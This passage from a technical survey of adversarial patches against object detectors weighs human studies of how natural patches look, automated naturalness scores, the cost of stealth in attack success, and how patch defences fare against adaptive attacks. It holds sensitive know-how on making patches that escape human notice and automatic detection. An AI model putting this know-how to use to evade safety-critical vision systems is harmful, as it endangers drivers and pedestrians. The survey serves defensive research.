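If each voter chose four of the 16 patches at random, a patch would be chosen by about 11 voters (25%), with a standard deviation of about 3. The winner's lead is therefore real, and the five patches with three votes or fewer did clearly worse than chance. The other ten received 8 to 17 votes, all within two standard deviations of chance, so their order means little.

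A vote like this ranks the patches but does not measure how natural any of them looks. Each voter had to pick four of the 16 patches, so some would have scored well even if all of them had looked absurd, and a low score does not show that a patch looked unnatural. The winner's 75.56% might have been much lower against more realistic patches. Voters judged each patch in isolation, so the result concerns realism and not how a patch looks on someone's chest.

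Yan and colleagues could have added ordinary pictures of similar subjects to the ballot. If voters had chosen the best patch about as often as a real photograph of a bird, that would have been evidence that the patch passes for one. The 2020 study *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image* shows what such a control adds. On 102 answer sheets, participants marked the images they thought contained a synthetic patch.

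| Image | Marked as containing a patch |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12.15% |
| With the study's own patch | 36.96% |
| With a patch from PS-GAN, an earlier generator-based attack | 89.90% |
| With the patch of Brown and colleagues | 93.63% |

People suspected about one in eight of the control images, which contained no patch. If they raised false alarms at the same rate on the patched images, they actually detected the study's own patch about 28% of the time, since $(0.3696-0.1215)/(1-0.1215)\approx0.28$. Readers need the control result to make this correction.

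Recent studies show participants both clean and altered images. *IAP* (2025) tested a patch designed to be invisible on 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom knew about adversarial examples. They saw each altered image next to its clean original and could answer that either, both or neither was adversarial. They identified the IAP image 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older attack. This is good evidence that the patch is hard to see, because the participants were looking for it and could compare the image with the original. In *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for such tests, every participant sees real and adversarial images and rates on a five-point scale how sure they are that someone modified each one. The framework includes six attention checks, and anyone who fails two counts as inattentive.

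### Scores that need no people

Human studies are slow, so many researchers score appearance with software. The most common scores compare the altered image with a reference. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows. LPIPS compares a neural network's responses to the two images, and E-LPIPS averages such comparisons over random changes to the images.

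Li and colleagues instead trained a network on the PAN ratings. Their Dual Prior Alignment (DPA) network turns an image into a list of numbers $f$ and compares it with five learned vectors $z_1,\dots,z_5$, one for each rating. The probability of rating $\ell$ and the predicted score $\hat y$ are

$$p_\ell=\frac{\exp(\cos(f,z_\ell))}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}\exp(\cos(f,z_j))},\qquad \hat y=\sum_{\ell=1}^{5}\ell\,p_\ell$$

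During training, one loss pulls the probabilities towards the distribution of people's ratings, and another pulls the score towards their average. A third penalises differences between the image regions that influence the network and those that people looked at. Because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the formula as printed can only produce scores from about 1.9 to 4.1, so the network cannot give an extreme rating. This hardly matters for ranking attacks.

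The table gives the rank correlation between each score and people's average ratings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the middle column, Li and colleagues trained the networks on six of the seven finishes and tested them on the seventh, repeating this for each finish. For the last column, they stuck printed patterns on a toy car and took 504 photographs.

| Score | Simulated images | Finishes absent from training | Toy-car photographs |
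|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| E-LPIPS | 0.41 | 0.15 | −0.38 |
| ResNet-50 trained on the ratings | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

LPIPS and E-LPIPS correlate with human ratings of naturalness in opposite directions on the simulated images and the photographs, so neither score can be read the same way on both sets. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial patterns also distort how the networks inside these measures respond. They advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to judge the naturalness of physical attacks, though they consider SSIM the best substitute if DPA is unavailable.

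A similarity score can measure how closely a patch follows a chosen picture, as it did for AdvART, but not whether the picture suits a T-shirt or whether a harmless decal would have changed the scene just as much. Computing it also requires a matching reference image, which a photographer in the street rarely has.

DPA can give a rough ranking of attacks similar to those in its training images. Most of its accuracy comes from the human ratings, because an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them reached 0.69 without the gaze data. On photographs, a correlation of 0.43 is too weak to settle a close comparison. Li and colleagues added the DPA score to DAS's objective, and 11 new participants rated the resulting patterns up to 19% higher than the originals. The new ratings matter because an optimiser can raise a network's score without improving what people see.

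Language models are another substitute for human raters. MAGIC, a system by Xing and colleagues, uses GPT-4o to write prompts for an image generator, choose where to place the resulting patch in a traffic scene, and check the result. For the check, MAGIC prompts GPT-4o to imagine being a human observer and score the patch's naturalness from 0 to 1. If this score or the detector's confidence in the false object is too low, MAGIC tries again.

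Averaged over six scenes, the judge's scores were 0.29 for patches from an earlier attack placed at random, 0.66 for such patches when GPT-4o chose the positions, and 0.94 for MAGIC's own patches. This comparison is circular because MAGIC output only patches that the judge had accepted, and the same model had also chosen their positions. The judge's instructions mention only location and size, so a garish panel in a sensible place could score highly. Its scores are useful as a quick check for patches floating in the sky, but they do not measure realism or whether people would notice a patch. Xing and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings. A newer model might judge better than GPT-4o, but its scores would also need checking against human ratings.

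### Noticing without being asked

No published study seems to have shown a printed adversarial patch to people who did not know to look for one. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes the closest test, which used light instead of print. A canopy with two slots lets sunlight cast bright stripes on a shaded road, and lane-detection software takes them for lane markings. The researchers showed driving scenes to participants without telling them the purpose, and 83.6% failed to detect the stripes. But stripes of sunlight are common on roads, so the result may not extend to a printed picture on a person's chest.

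*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) measures how people would react to a pattern instead of how natural it looks to them. Participants saw frames from a car approaching a road patch with adversarial dirt patterns and were asked whether they would take over the steering. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% would have done so before the attack began to take effect. For two less visible versions, the takeover rates 2.5 and 3 seconds before the attack succeeded were similar to those for a plain road patch without the dirt. The study has a benign control and measures something that matters for safety, but a driver might notice a strange patch and still see no reason to take over.

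*Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (Deng, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish whether people notice something from whether it looks natural to them. (This is not the Deng who worked with Karam on visibility thresholds.) Deng tracked the gaze of 59 people through their webcams while they judged whether AI had edited a photograph. Small edits covered 5% to 10% of the picture and large ones 25% to 40%. Some edits were plausible, such as replacing a dog with a cat, and others were implausible, such as replacing the dog with a toaster. People spent about 16% of their viewing time on small edits and 60% on large ones. Plausibility had no detectable effect on how much attention an edit drew for its size, but implausible edits were easier to identify as fake.

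If patches behave the same way, people would still look at a large patch with a natural subject, but they might not suspect it. However, Deng's participants knew that some of the pictures contained edits and were searching for them, unlike people passing a stranger in the street.

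## What stealth costs in attack success

Making a patch look ordinary somewhat limits an attacker's choice of pixels, and most researchers expect this to weaken the attack. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic-sign recognition attacks, describes the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth as inherent. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off in patches that people wear, because strong ones often have high contrast and look implausible. A short mathematical argument supports the expected trade-off, but it relies on conditions that experiments often don't meet.

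### Why a smaller set should give a weaker attack

Let $U$ be the set of all patches of a given size, $N$ the subset that look natural, and $L$ the attack loss, where lower means a stronger attack. Every patch in $N$ is also in $U$, so

$$\min_{\delta\in U}L(\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\delta\in N}L(\delta)$$

Yan and colleagues say natural-looking attacks tend to be weak because requiring a patch to look natural shrinks the space the attacker can search. The best natural patch can therefore equal the best unconstrained one but cannot beat it.

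A similar result holds for an attacker who adds a penalty $R$ for looking unnatural, with weight $w$. Suppose $\delta_1$ minimises $L+w_1R$ and $\delta_2$ minimises $L+w_2R$, where $w_2$ is the larger weight. Each pattern is at least as good as the other on its own objective:

$$L(\delta_1)+w_1R(\delta_1)\le L(\delta_2)+w_1R(\delta_2),\qquad L(\delta_2)+w_2R(\delta_2)\le L(\delta_1)+w_2R(\delta_1)$$

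Adding the two inequalities gives $R(\delta_2)\le R(\delta_1)$, and the left-hand inequality then gives $L(\delta_1)\le L(\delta_2)$. So a larger weight on appearance cannot improve the attack loss of the best pattern.

Both results concern the best possible patterns and the loss used during optimisation. An experiment measures something else, namely how well the patterns that the optimiser happened to find do in a test. Let $c\ge 0$ be the gap between the two minima above. Let $e$ be how far above its minimum each search stops, and $m$ how much higher a patch's loss is in the test than in the optimisation. Then

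$$\text{measured cost}=c+(e_N-e_U)+(m_N-m_U)$$

The last two terms can be negative. For example, the lowest possible loss might be 0.10 for unconstrained patches and 0.15 for natural ones. If the unconstrained search stops 0.08 above its minimum and the natural search stops 0.01 above its minimum, the unconstrained patch ends with a loss of 0.18 and the natural one with 0.16.

### How the conditions fail

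Natural patches are a subset of unconstrained ones only if both have the same size, shape and resolution. If a camouflage suit beats a chest patch, we therefore can't infer how much a natural look reduces attack success. The "unconstrained" patch in a comparison is also rarely free of constraints. Most papers use the patch from Thys et al., whose smoothness penalty discourages detailed images, such as grass, that an image generator can produce freely.

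Optimisers also rarely find the best pattern. One method's results can differ by several points between random starts, as they did for the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch, and Lin and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing a lot of tuning to make patches both stealthy and strong. A natural picture may also be a better starting point than noise. In *MVPatch*, which pulls a patch towards a reference picture, the unaltered picture lowered the mean AP of eight detectors to 65.7, compared with 75.1 for random noise.

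The loss only simulates what the attacker wants, which is a pattern that works in front of a camera, often against a detector she has never seen. A constraint can therefore worsen the loss but improve results that the loss doesn't measure. For example, limiting total variation helped patterns survive printing, and limiting frequency helped them succeed against defended networks.

### Changing one setting at a time

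The cleanest way to measure how much stealth reduces attack success is to vary only the strength of the stealth constraint. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this with camouflage that covers a whole car. Stable Diffusion generates the texture from a text prompt, and a program wraps it around a 3D model of an Audi and passes the result to YOLOv3. The attacker keeps the prompt's vector fixed and optimises a second vector appended to it. After every update, the program clips each number in the second vector to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so a small $\tau$ keeps the picture close to the prompt.

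They made five textures for the prompt "yellow black graffiti". The car's AP on the same detector was 71.2 with normal paint and 64.2 with random camouflage.

| Limit $\tau$ | YOLOv3's AP on the car | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 44.9 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 47.9 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 48.1 | 1.46 |
| None | 52.0 | 1.71 |

Loosening the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 made the attack much stronger and the texture less natural. Beyond 0.5, the attack weakened, and the textures mostly looked less natural too. Lyu and colleagues describe the table as a trade-off in which a looser limit strengthens the attack, but only the step from 0.1 to 0.5 fits that description.

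Removing the limit of 0.5 only adds vectors to the search, so an optimiser that found the best vector could not have done worse without the limit. Either the search missed the best vector, or the loss it minimised, which depends on the detector's single highest score in each image, did not match AP on the test images. Lyu and colleagues report one result for each setting, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

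The naturalness scores appear to be average ranks, since they add up to 14.83 and the ranks 1 to 5 add up to 15. Like the votes on Diff-NAT's patches, they rank the textures without showing that people would accept any of them on a real car. Participants also judged how well each texture matched the prompt. In their main results, Lyu and colleagues list an AP of 47.9 for this prompt, the same as for $\tau=1$, so they seem to have used that setting, even though $\tau=0.5$ gave a stronger attack and a more natural texture.

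*BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) limits a patch in a similar way. (This is not the Wang who worked on AdvTiles.) The attacker chooses a picture, adds noise to it up to the halfway level, and tunes the empty-prompt vectors until Stable Diffusion can restore the picture almost exactly. The attacker then adjusts the half-noised version so that the restored picture hides people from a detector, changing each value by at most a bound $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues tried several bounds and chose 0.5 as the best balance.

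They also ran the process a second time, starting from the finished patch. This lets the optimiser change the patch by the full allowed amount again, so it works like a looser bound. To measure how much of the reference picture remained, they had GPT-4o describe that picture and used CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, to score how well the patch matched the description.

| Detector attacked | Success rate, one round → two | Match with description, one round → two |
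|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% → 86.1% | 77.1% → 72.1% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% → 79.1% | 77.6% → 69.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% → 69.9% | 73.2% → 60.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% → 38.5% | 72.9% → 60.8% |

The second round always strengthened the attack and made the patch less similar to its description, but the size of the trade-off varied. Attack success rose 3.2 points on YOLOv3-tiny while similarity fell 5 points, and it rose 1.2 points on Faster R-CNN while similarity fell 12. Similarity shows whether a patch still depicts the same subject, but not necessarily whether it looks natural, since a garish dog might match "a dog" quite well.

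*MVPatch* has the most detailed sweep. Its loss adds the squared difference between the patch and a reference picture, multiplied by a weight, and the researchers tested nine values of this weight from 1 to 3. From the lowest weight to the highest, the mean AP of eight detectors rose from 32.3 to 39.7, so the attack weakened by 7.4 points. A naturalness score based on similarity to the reference rose from 36 to 81, and 20 participants generally perceived patches scoring above 75 as more natural. The AP fell at three of the eight increases in weight, by up to 1.3 points. By the argument above, a perfect optimiser would not have produced these reversals in its own loss, so they give a rough idea of the noise.

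The noise may be larger than that. The researchers chose a weight of 2.5, and the patch with that weight scored 36.6 in the sweep, but the patch in their main comparison scored 32.2. That patch had a cosine similarity to the reference of 97.9%, the same as the sweep's patch for a weight of 1.25, compared with 99.3% for the sweep's patch for 2.5. The main comparison may therefore use a less natural patch than the paper states.

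The same researchers also made a patch with no similarity term, using the same five detectors and photographs. The figures here are averages of their published AP scores. The two natural patches used different reference pictures.

| Detectors tested | No similarity term | Natural patch 1 | Natural patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five used in the optimisation | 16.9 | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| Three others | 39.4 | 44.1 | 45.6 |
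| All eight | 25.4 | 32.2 | 35.2 |

Making the patches look natural weakened the attack by 8 to 12 points of AP on the detectors used to optimise them and by about 5 or 6 points on the others. Guesmi and colleagues found that removing the similarity term from DAP strengthened the attack by 4 points on YOLOv3-tiny. This one way of making a patch look natural therefore weakens the attack by roughly 4 to 12 points of AP when researchers paste the patches into pedestrian photographs and test them on the detectors used in the optimisation. The range covers only YOLOv2, v3, v4 and their smaller versions, all released by 2020.

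### Comparing different methods

Attack methods differ in many ways besides how natural their patches look, so comparisons between them don't isolate the effect of stealth. Hu and colleagues described the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch as competitive with less natural patches. In the figures that Guesmi and colleagues tabulated for five YOLO detectors, AP was 1 to 12 points higher with this patch than with the patch of Thys and colleagues, which is close to the range above.

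The gap was far larger in the tests of *MVPatch*. When all patches were made and tested on YOLOv2, the AP was 4.7 for the patch of Thys and colleagues, 32.3 for a natural patch from its own method, and 38.0 for the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch. Guesmi and colleagues report 12.1 for that last case. The disagreement is wider for patches made on YOLOv4-tiny, where the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch has an AP of 8.7 in the original paper, 23.7 in the table by Yan and colleagues and 57.5 in *MVPatch*, although all three tested it on INRIA photographs. The size of the patch on the body, how the patch was chosen from several runs and which boxes count as correct could each contribute, so a difference of a few points between methods from different papers means little.

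Yan and colleagues compare their method, Diff-NAT, with seven other natural-looking attacks. The table gives AP on the detector each patch was made for.

| Detector | Diff-NAT | Best of the other natural attacks |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 4.4 | 9.7 (PG-ECAP, a prompt-guided attack) |
| YOLOv3 | 22.9 | 28.5 (Lin and colleagues) |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 5.6 | 6.5 (DAP) |
| YOLOv4 | 13.7 | 15.0 (Lin and colleagues) |
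| YOLOv4-tiny | 9.6 | 17.0 (DAP) |
| Faster R-CNN | 32.0 | 37.7 (Lin and colleagues) |

Diff-NAT was strongest on every detector in this white-box test. Yan and colleagues also tested patches on detectors other than the ones they were made for, and in 11 of these 30 combinations another natural attack was stronger than Diff-NAT. The patch by Lin and colleagues for YOLOv4 lowered that detector to 15.0 but left YOLOv3 at 67.2, so the choice of training detector can matter much more than the choice of method.

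The table contains no unconstrained patch, so it cannot show how much a natural look reduces attack success. Guesmi and colleagues tested the unconstrained patch of Thys and colleagues on the same YOLO detectors, where it scored between 2.1 and 22.5. If those figures were comparable with the table's, Diff-NAT would be at most 6 points weaker than that patch, and stronger on YOLOv3-tiny. They may not be, because Yan and colleagues seem to have copied some of the table's figures and measured others. DAP has no entries for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, and its 6.54 on YOLOv3-tiny is the figure from its own paper.

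A newer method also has a better optimiser, better loss and larger generator than a patch from 2019. To isolate how much the natural look reduces attack success, Yan and colleagues would have to run their optimiser directly on the pixels with the same loss, patch size and number of steps. Resolution and prompt also need to match, because each changed AP by more than 30 points in their ablation.

### Newer detectors

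Most of these comparisons stop at YOLOv4 or YOLOv5. The August 2025 version of *BadPatch* also tested patches on YOLOv10s, YOLOv12s and RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based detector. The table gives success rates in percent on INRIA. The patch of Thys and colleagues was optimised on YOLOv2, and the other optimised patches were made on YOLOv4-tiny.

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny | YOLOv5s | YOLOv10s | YOLOv12s | RT-DETR |
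|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (unconstrained) | 56.8 | 49.3 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 32.1 |
| Thys and colleagues | 69.0 | 53.4 | 35.1 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Naturalistic Adversarial Patch | 78.9 | 41.4 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 48.3 |
| Lin and colleagues | 75.0 | 40.7 | 23.1 | 26.0 | 39.7 |
| DAP | 46.0 | 43.0 | 20.7 | 23.0 | 25.6 |
| BadPatch | 79.1 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 46.5 |
| BadPatch's picture before optimisation | 36.9 | 35.0 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 27.3 |
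| Random noise | 26.9 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 15.6 |

On YOLOv4-tiny, three natural attacks did far better than T-SEA, which was made on the same detector. On YOLOv12s, the natural patches beat an ordinary picture by only 4 to 9 points, while T-SEA beat it by 45. BadPatch reached 63.7% on YOLOv12s only with direct access to that detector, barely more than T-SEA achieved without using it. On RT-DETR, the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch and BadPatch did best.

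T-SEA's advantage on the newer YOLO models may come from its techniques for transferring between detectors, which the natural attacks in the table lack, rather than from its freedom to look strange. The patch of Thys and colleagues, which also lacks these techniques, was only 2 to 5 points better than the best natural patch on YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026) note in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that researchers usually make a patch for a single model, and that such patches transfer poorly. They optimise against several detectors together. The patch in *MVPatch* used five detectors and kept its natural look, so optimising for transfer is compatible with looking natural.

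Wang and colleagues claim that BadPatch improves on the patch of Thys and colleagues by 10.1 points on YOLOv4-tiny. However, BadPatch was trained on YOLOv4-tiny, while the older patch was transferred from YOLOv2. The paper labels the older patch a white-box attack, but YOLOv2 is not among the 11 detectors tested, so all of that patch's results are transfer results.

The choice of metric can change which patch ranks as stronger. On INRIA with YOLOv4-tiny, the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch had a higher success rate than T-SEA (78.9% compared with 56.8%), but T-SEA reduced the detector's AP slightly more (to 12.2, compared with 13.7). Success rate is measured here at a single confidence threshold of 0.5, while false detections can also lower AP.

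Some of the differences in attack success come from the detector rather than the patch. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which uses smoothed patches to change the colour that software reads from a traffic light, found YOLOv7 slightly more vulnerable than YOLOv8. The paper attributes this to the newer model's training and regularisation. It also found that traffic lights were easier to attack when they appeared larger in the image.

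### In front of a camera

In the physical tests of *MVPatch*, volunteers held an iPad showing each patch against their chests while an iPhone photographed them at four distances and four angles. YOLOv2 reported a person only when its confidence was at least 75%.

| Image on the screen | Share of photographs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 5.0% |
| Thys and colleagues | 13.6% |
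| Naturalistic Adversarial Patch, two versions | 8.3% and 19.4% |
| MVPatch, two versions | 22.6% and 26.3% |

This reverses the digital result on the same detector, where the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's AP to 4.7 and the two MVPatches reduced it only to 30.3 and 32.1. But the physical test favoured the new patches, because their colour penalty used the colours of an iPad, while Thys and colleagues had designed theirs for a printer. The researchers also did not photograph the version without the similarity term, so the test does not isolate the effect of the natural look.

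At 1 m, MVPatch succeeded in 71.67% of photographs and the patch of Thys and colleagues in 63.46%. The distance test used 3,984 photographs, about 200 for each combination of five images and four distances. The 8-point gap would be less than two standard errors even if the photographs were independent, and they are not, because they show the same few volunteers. Both patches weakened beyond 1 m, while the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch and AdvTexture, a repeating pattern for clothes, worked best at 2 m. MVPatch did best at 0°, 30° and 60°, but the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch and AdvTexture did better at 90°.

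Other physical comparisons give the opposite result. In the outdoor test by Cheng and colleagues, T-SEA succeeded more than twice as often as the Naturalistic Adversarial Patch. The two methods also differ in how they handle transfer, so this gap, like the one in favour of MVPatch, cannot be attributed to appearance alone.

The evidence on car camouflage has the same gap. In simulation, the camouflage by Lyu and colleagues reduced mean AP over six detectors to 49.5, slightly lower than the 50.4 for ACTIVE, the strongest of four earlier camouflages. ACTIVE was 1.2 points stronger on YOLOv3, the detector Lyu and colleagues optimised against, but theirs was 1.3 points stronger on average on the other five. Forty-five people rated its naturalness at 2.84 out of 5, compared with 1.84 for ACTIVE and 4.68 for normal paint. The more natural texture thus did not measurably weaken the attack, although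 ACTIVE also includes a smoothness loss and so is not fully unconstrained.

For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues photographed 1:12 scale models, and their camouflage lowered YOLOv3's AP from 70.5 to 36.3. They report physical results only for the normal car and their own camouflage, so the comparison with ACTIVE comes only from simulation.

### Why simulated gaps may not carry over

Researchers could still estimate how much stealth reduces attack success without printing anything if success in simulation predicted success in photographs. In *REAP* (2022), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tested this for patches on traffic signs. They collected 14,651 signs from street photographs and worked out how a patch on each sign would look from the camera's position and in that light. They modelled the light with the formula $\alpha P+\beta$, which adjusts the contrast and brightness of the patch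 $P$ to match those of the sign. To check the method, they photographed 44 signs with and without a real patch and compared the real patches with the simulated ones.

They also built the simpler kind of test that earlier papers used, pasting one drawn sign for each shape at random places on backgrounds and rotating it by up to 15°. The table gives success rates in percent for white-box attacks on three detectors, one of which, DINO, is a transformer. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the sign or mislabels it.

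| Detector | One 10 × 10 inch patch, simple | Same, realistic | Two 10 × 20 inch patches, simple | Same, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

The simple test overestimated every attack and ranked the detectors' vulnerability in the wrong order. For the small patch, YOLOF looked 15 points more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN in the simple test but was no more vulnerable in the realistic one. With the large patches, DINO went from least vulnerable in the simple test to second most vulnerable in the realistic one. Hingun and colleagues compared the results sign by sign and found no clear relationship between the two tests. Since a 15-point difference between detectors disappeared in the realistic test, a difference of 4 to 12 points between a natural and an unconstrained patch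 could too.

Lighting affected attack success the most. Leaving out the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, much more than leaving out perspective did. Adding random colour changes or noise to the optimisation did not help the attacker. The patch has to work under a specific kind of dimming that the usual random changes do not imitate well.

*REAP* covers only unconstrained patches, so it cannot show whether a natural patch would lose more or less under realistic light. It is also a simulation, and the researchers checked the patches' appearance against photographs but not the detectors' responses. It does measure how much success drops when a patch is made stealthier by shrinking it. Replacing the two large patches with one small patch, a quarter of the area, cut realistic success from between 82% and 86% to between 28% and 39%. Hingun and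 colleagues point out that even the small patch would probably draw attention, and that earlier successes on stop signs used patches about as large as their largest.

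## Whether smooth and natural patches escape automatic patch detection

A patch that people overlook may still be easy for software to find. Many defences search each image for a region that resembles a patch, then blur it, blank it out or repaint it before the image reaches the classifier or detector.

### What the software searches for

Unconstrained patches tend to be full of sharp, high-contrast detail. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS, 2018) relies on the observation that patches concentrate high-frequency changes in one place. It computes the image gradient, meaning the differences between neighbouring pixels, and suppresses the regions where these differences are large.

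Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used entropy instead, which measures how varied the pixel values in a small window are. If a share $p_k$ of the pixels has the value $k$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Jedi slides a window across the image and marks the places with high entropy. A window of one colour has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is half black and half white has 1 bit. A small network then completes the outline of the suspected patch, and Jedi fills the area in from its surroundings. *SpaNN* (2025) presents Jedi as an algorithm that sets the entropy threshold from clean images and reports an attack if the label changes after the area is filled in.

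Other defences learn what patches look like from examples. SAC trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. NAPGuard trains one to draw boxes around patches and is designed particularly for natural-looking ones.

This suggests that smooth or natural patches should escape detection. A smooth patch has no steep differences between neighbouring pixels, a natural one should have about as much entropy as an ordinary photograph, and neither resembles the garish patches in a typical training set. Tarchoun and colleagues wrote that realistic patches made with GANs had already defeated gradient-based defences. But *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that they found high entropy even in natural-looking patches.

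Smoothness does not lower entropy, because entropy does not depend on where the pixels are. In the 4 × 4 grid used earlier for total variation, the checkerboard and the step from black to white both have an entropy of 1 bit, while the smooth ramp has 2 bits because it contains four shades instead of two. The argument that smooth patches escape detection is therefore stronger for LGS than for Jedi.

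### The 2025 re-evaluation

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences under the same conditions. The researchers used 13 white-box attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted the patches into photographs from the standard INRIA and COCO datasets to produce 94,000 images.

Without a defence, the detectors' AP on people averaged 30.7. It rose to about 76 with each of the three best defences (NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard), 71.6 with LGS, 60.9 with SAC and 58.9 with Jedi. LGS and Jedi ranked the other way round in Tarchoun and colleagues' own tests, where Jedi recovered up to 94% of successful attacks and LGS 75%.

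NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and rejects blocks of the image that don't resemble its training data. *PAD* (2024) needs no training on patches. It looks for regions whose content is largely unrelated to their surroundings and that change differently from the rest of the image when it is recompressed.

The table shows AP for five kinds of patch. The number in brackets is the overlap between the region the defence marked and the real patch, where 100 is a perfect match. The last two patches look natural.

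| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 52.4 (21) | 74.4 (65) | 68.4 (21) | 72.3 (21) |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 48.8 (21) | 79.2 (77) | 73.6 (24) | 68.0 (18) |
| AdvTexture | 44.4 | 58.8 (32) | 68.2 (49) | 72.8 (21) | 80.2 (44) |
| Naturalistic Adversarial Patch | 73.5 | 73.5 (0) | 81.3 (11) | 83.2 (25) | 80.5 (39) |
| Lin and colleagues | 71.2 | 71.4 (1) | 74.0 (35) | 84.6 (19) | 81.3 (13) |

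SAC missed almost all the natural patches, and NAPGuard located them much less accurately than other patches. PAD and NutNet, which don't learn from examples of patches, located natural patches about as well as other patches. So natural patches escape detectors that have learned a particular look.

However, these natural patches were too weak to be of much use to an attacker, even if they escaped detection. Detectors still had an AP above 70 with no defence, so the defences had less to repair. The researchers tested six defences, and in 11 of the 12 pairings of a defence with a natural patch, the final AP was higher than with any of the three other patches under the same defence.

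The researchers then tested whether natural patches are hard to find because their high frequencies blend in with the surroundings, as earlier work had suggested. They compared the frequency content of the five patches and found little difference between natural and other patches at high frequencies. They also computed the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features of a trained network. The three unconstrained patches were close together, and the natural ones were further away. The researchers concluded that natural patches are hard to defend against because they come from a different data distribution, not because of their high frequencies.

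This fits the earlier finding that image generators don't keep patches smooth. But none of the five had a frequency limit, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a patch that lacked high frequencies. It also leaves out LGS and Jedi, so it can't show whether natural patches escape defences that measure gradients or entropy.

Retraining supports the explanation that detectors miss patches unlike those in their training data. When the researchers retrained SAC, Adyolo (another learned detector) and NAPGuard on 60% of their images, AP rose by an average of 15.1 points over seven attacks. The average gain for the two natural patches was 8 points. The largest gain, 67 points, came from SAC on a patch type absent from the training data. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) also found that detection depends on which patches appeared in training. A classifier using features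 from the VGG16 network recognised patched COCO images 97% to 100% of the time when it had been trained on the same patch. Features from a vision transformer generalised better to unseen patches.

A defence can compare each image with what an ordinary image would contain. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) covers the image with a checkerboard mask and has a diffusion model redraw the hidden squares from the visible ones. It repeats this with the opposite squares, then replaces the regions that changed most. Its reported mean AP is 89.3 under attacks that hide objects. The method needs no assumption about the patch's frequency, but it may work less well on patches that resemble what the diffusion model would generate.

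The re-evaluation also included a physical test with 30 types of printed patch. Defences that did well in digital tests generally did well on the prints too. PAD was the exception, because it tended to mistake people for patches. The results are broken down by distance, angle and light but not by type of patch, so they don't show whether printed natural patches were harder to find.

### Attackers who know the defence

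All the comparisons so far tested a defence on existing patches. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises new patches against it.

Let $F$ be the set of patches that a defence catches. A test with finished patches shows only whether those patches are in $F$. The attacker wants the strongest patch outside it, with the loss

$$\min_{\delta\notin F}L(\delta)$$

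A defence is useful if this minimum is much higher than the minimum over all patches. A filter for steep gradients could catch every patch in a benchmark and still miss strong smooth ones that nobody had reason to make before the filter existed. Success against fixed patches is therefore weak evidence of success against smooth patches made to defeat the defence.

An early defence by Hayes (2018) looks for the pixels that dominate a classifier's decision and repaints them. Hayes found that an attacker restricted to a small set of pixels could not adapt to it, but then presented a simple attack that broke it.

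*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC but hardly affected PAD. The researchers consider LGS easy to bypass because an attacker can add smoothness to the attack objective, and Jedi harder because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the attack. They attribute PAD's resistance to a complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to use. This gives weaker assurance than Jedi's trade-off, because a better search might still find a patch that works.

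*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a defence's measured performance depends on the type of test. They tested defences for Faster R-CNN on videos of people wearing real AdvCaT camouflage, which its designers had made against the undefended detector. They also made new AdvCaT patterns against each defence and rendered them digitally. The table gives average precision (AP).

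| Defence | Existing clothes on video | New patterns made against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| LGS | 98.8 | 4.3 |
| Jedi | 92.9 | 0.7 |

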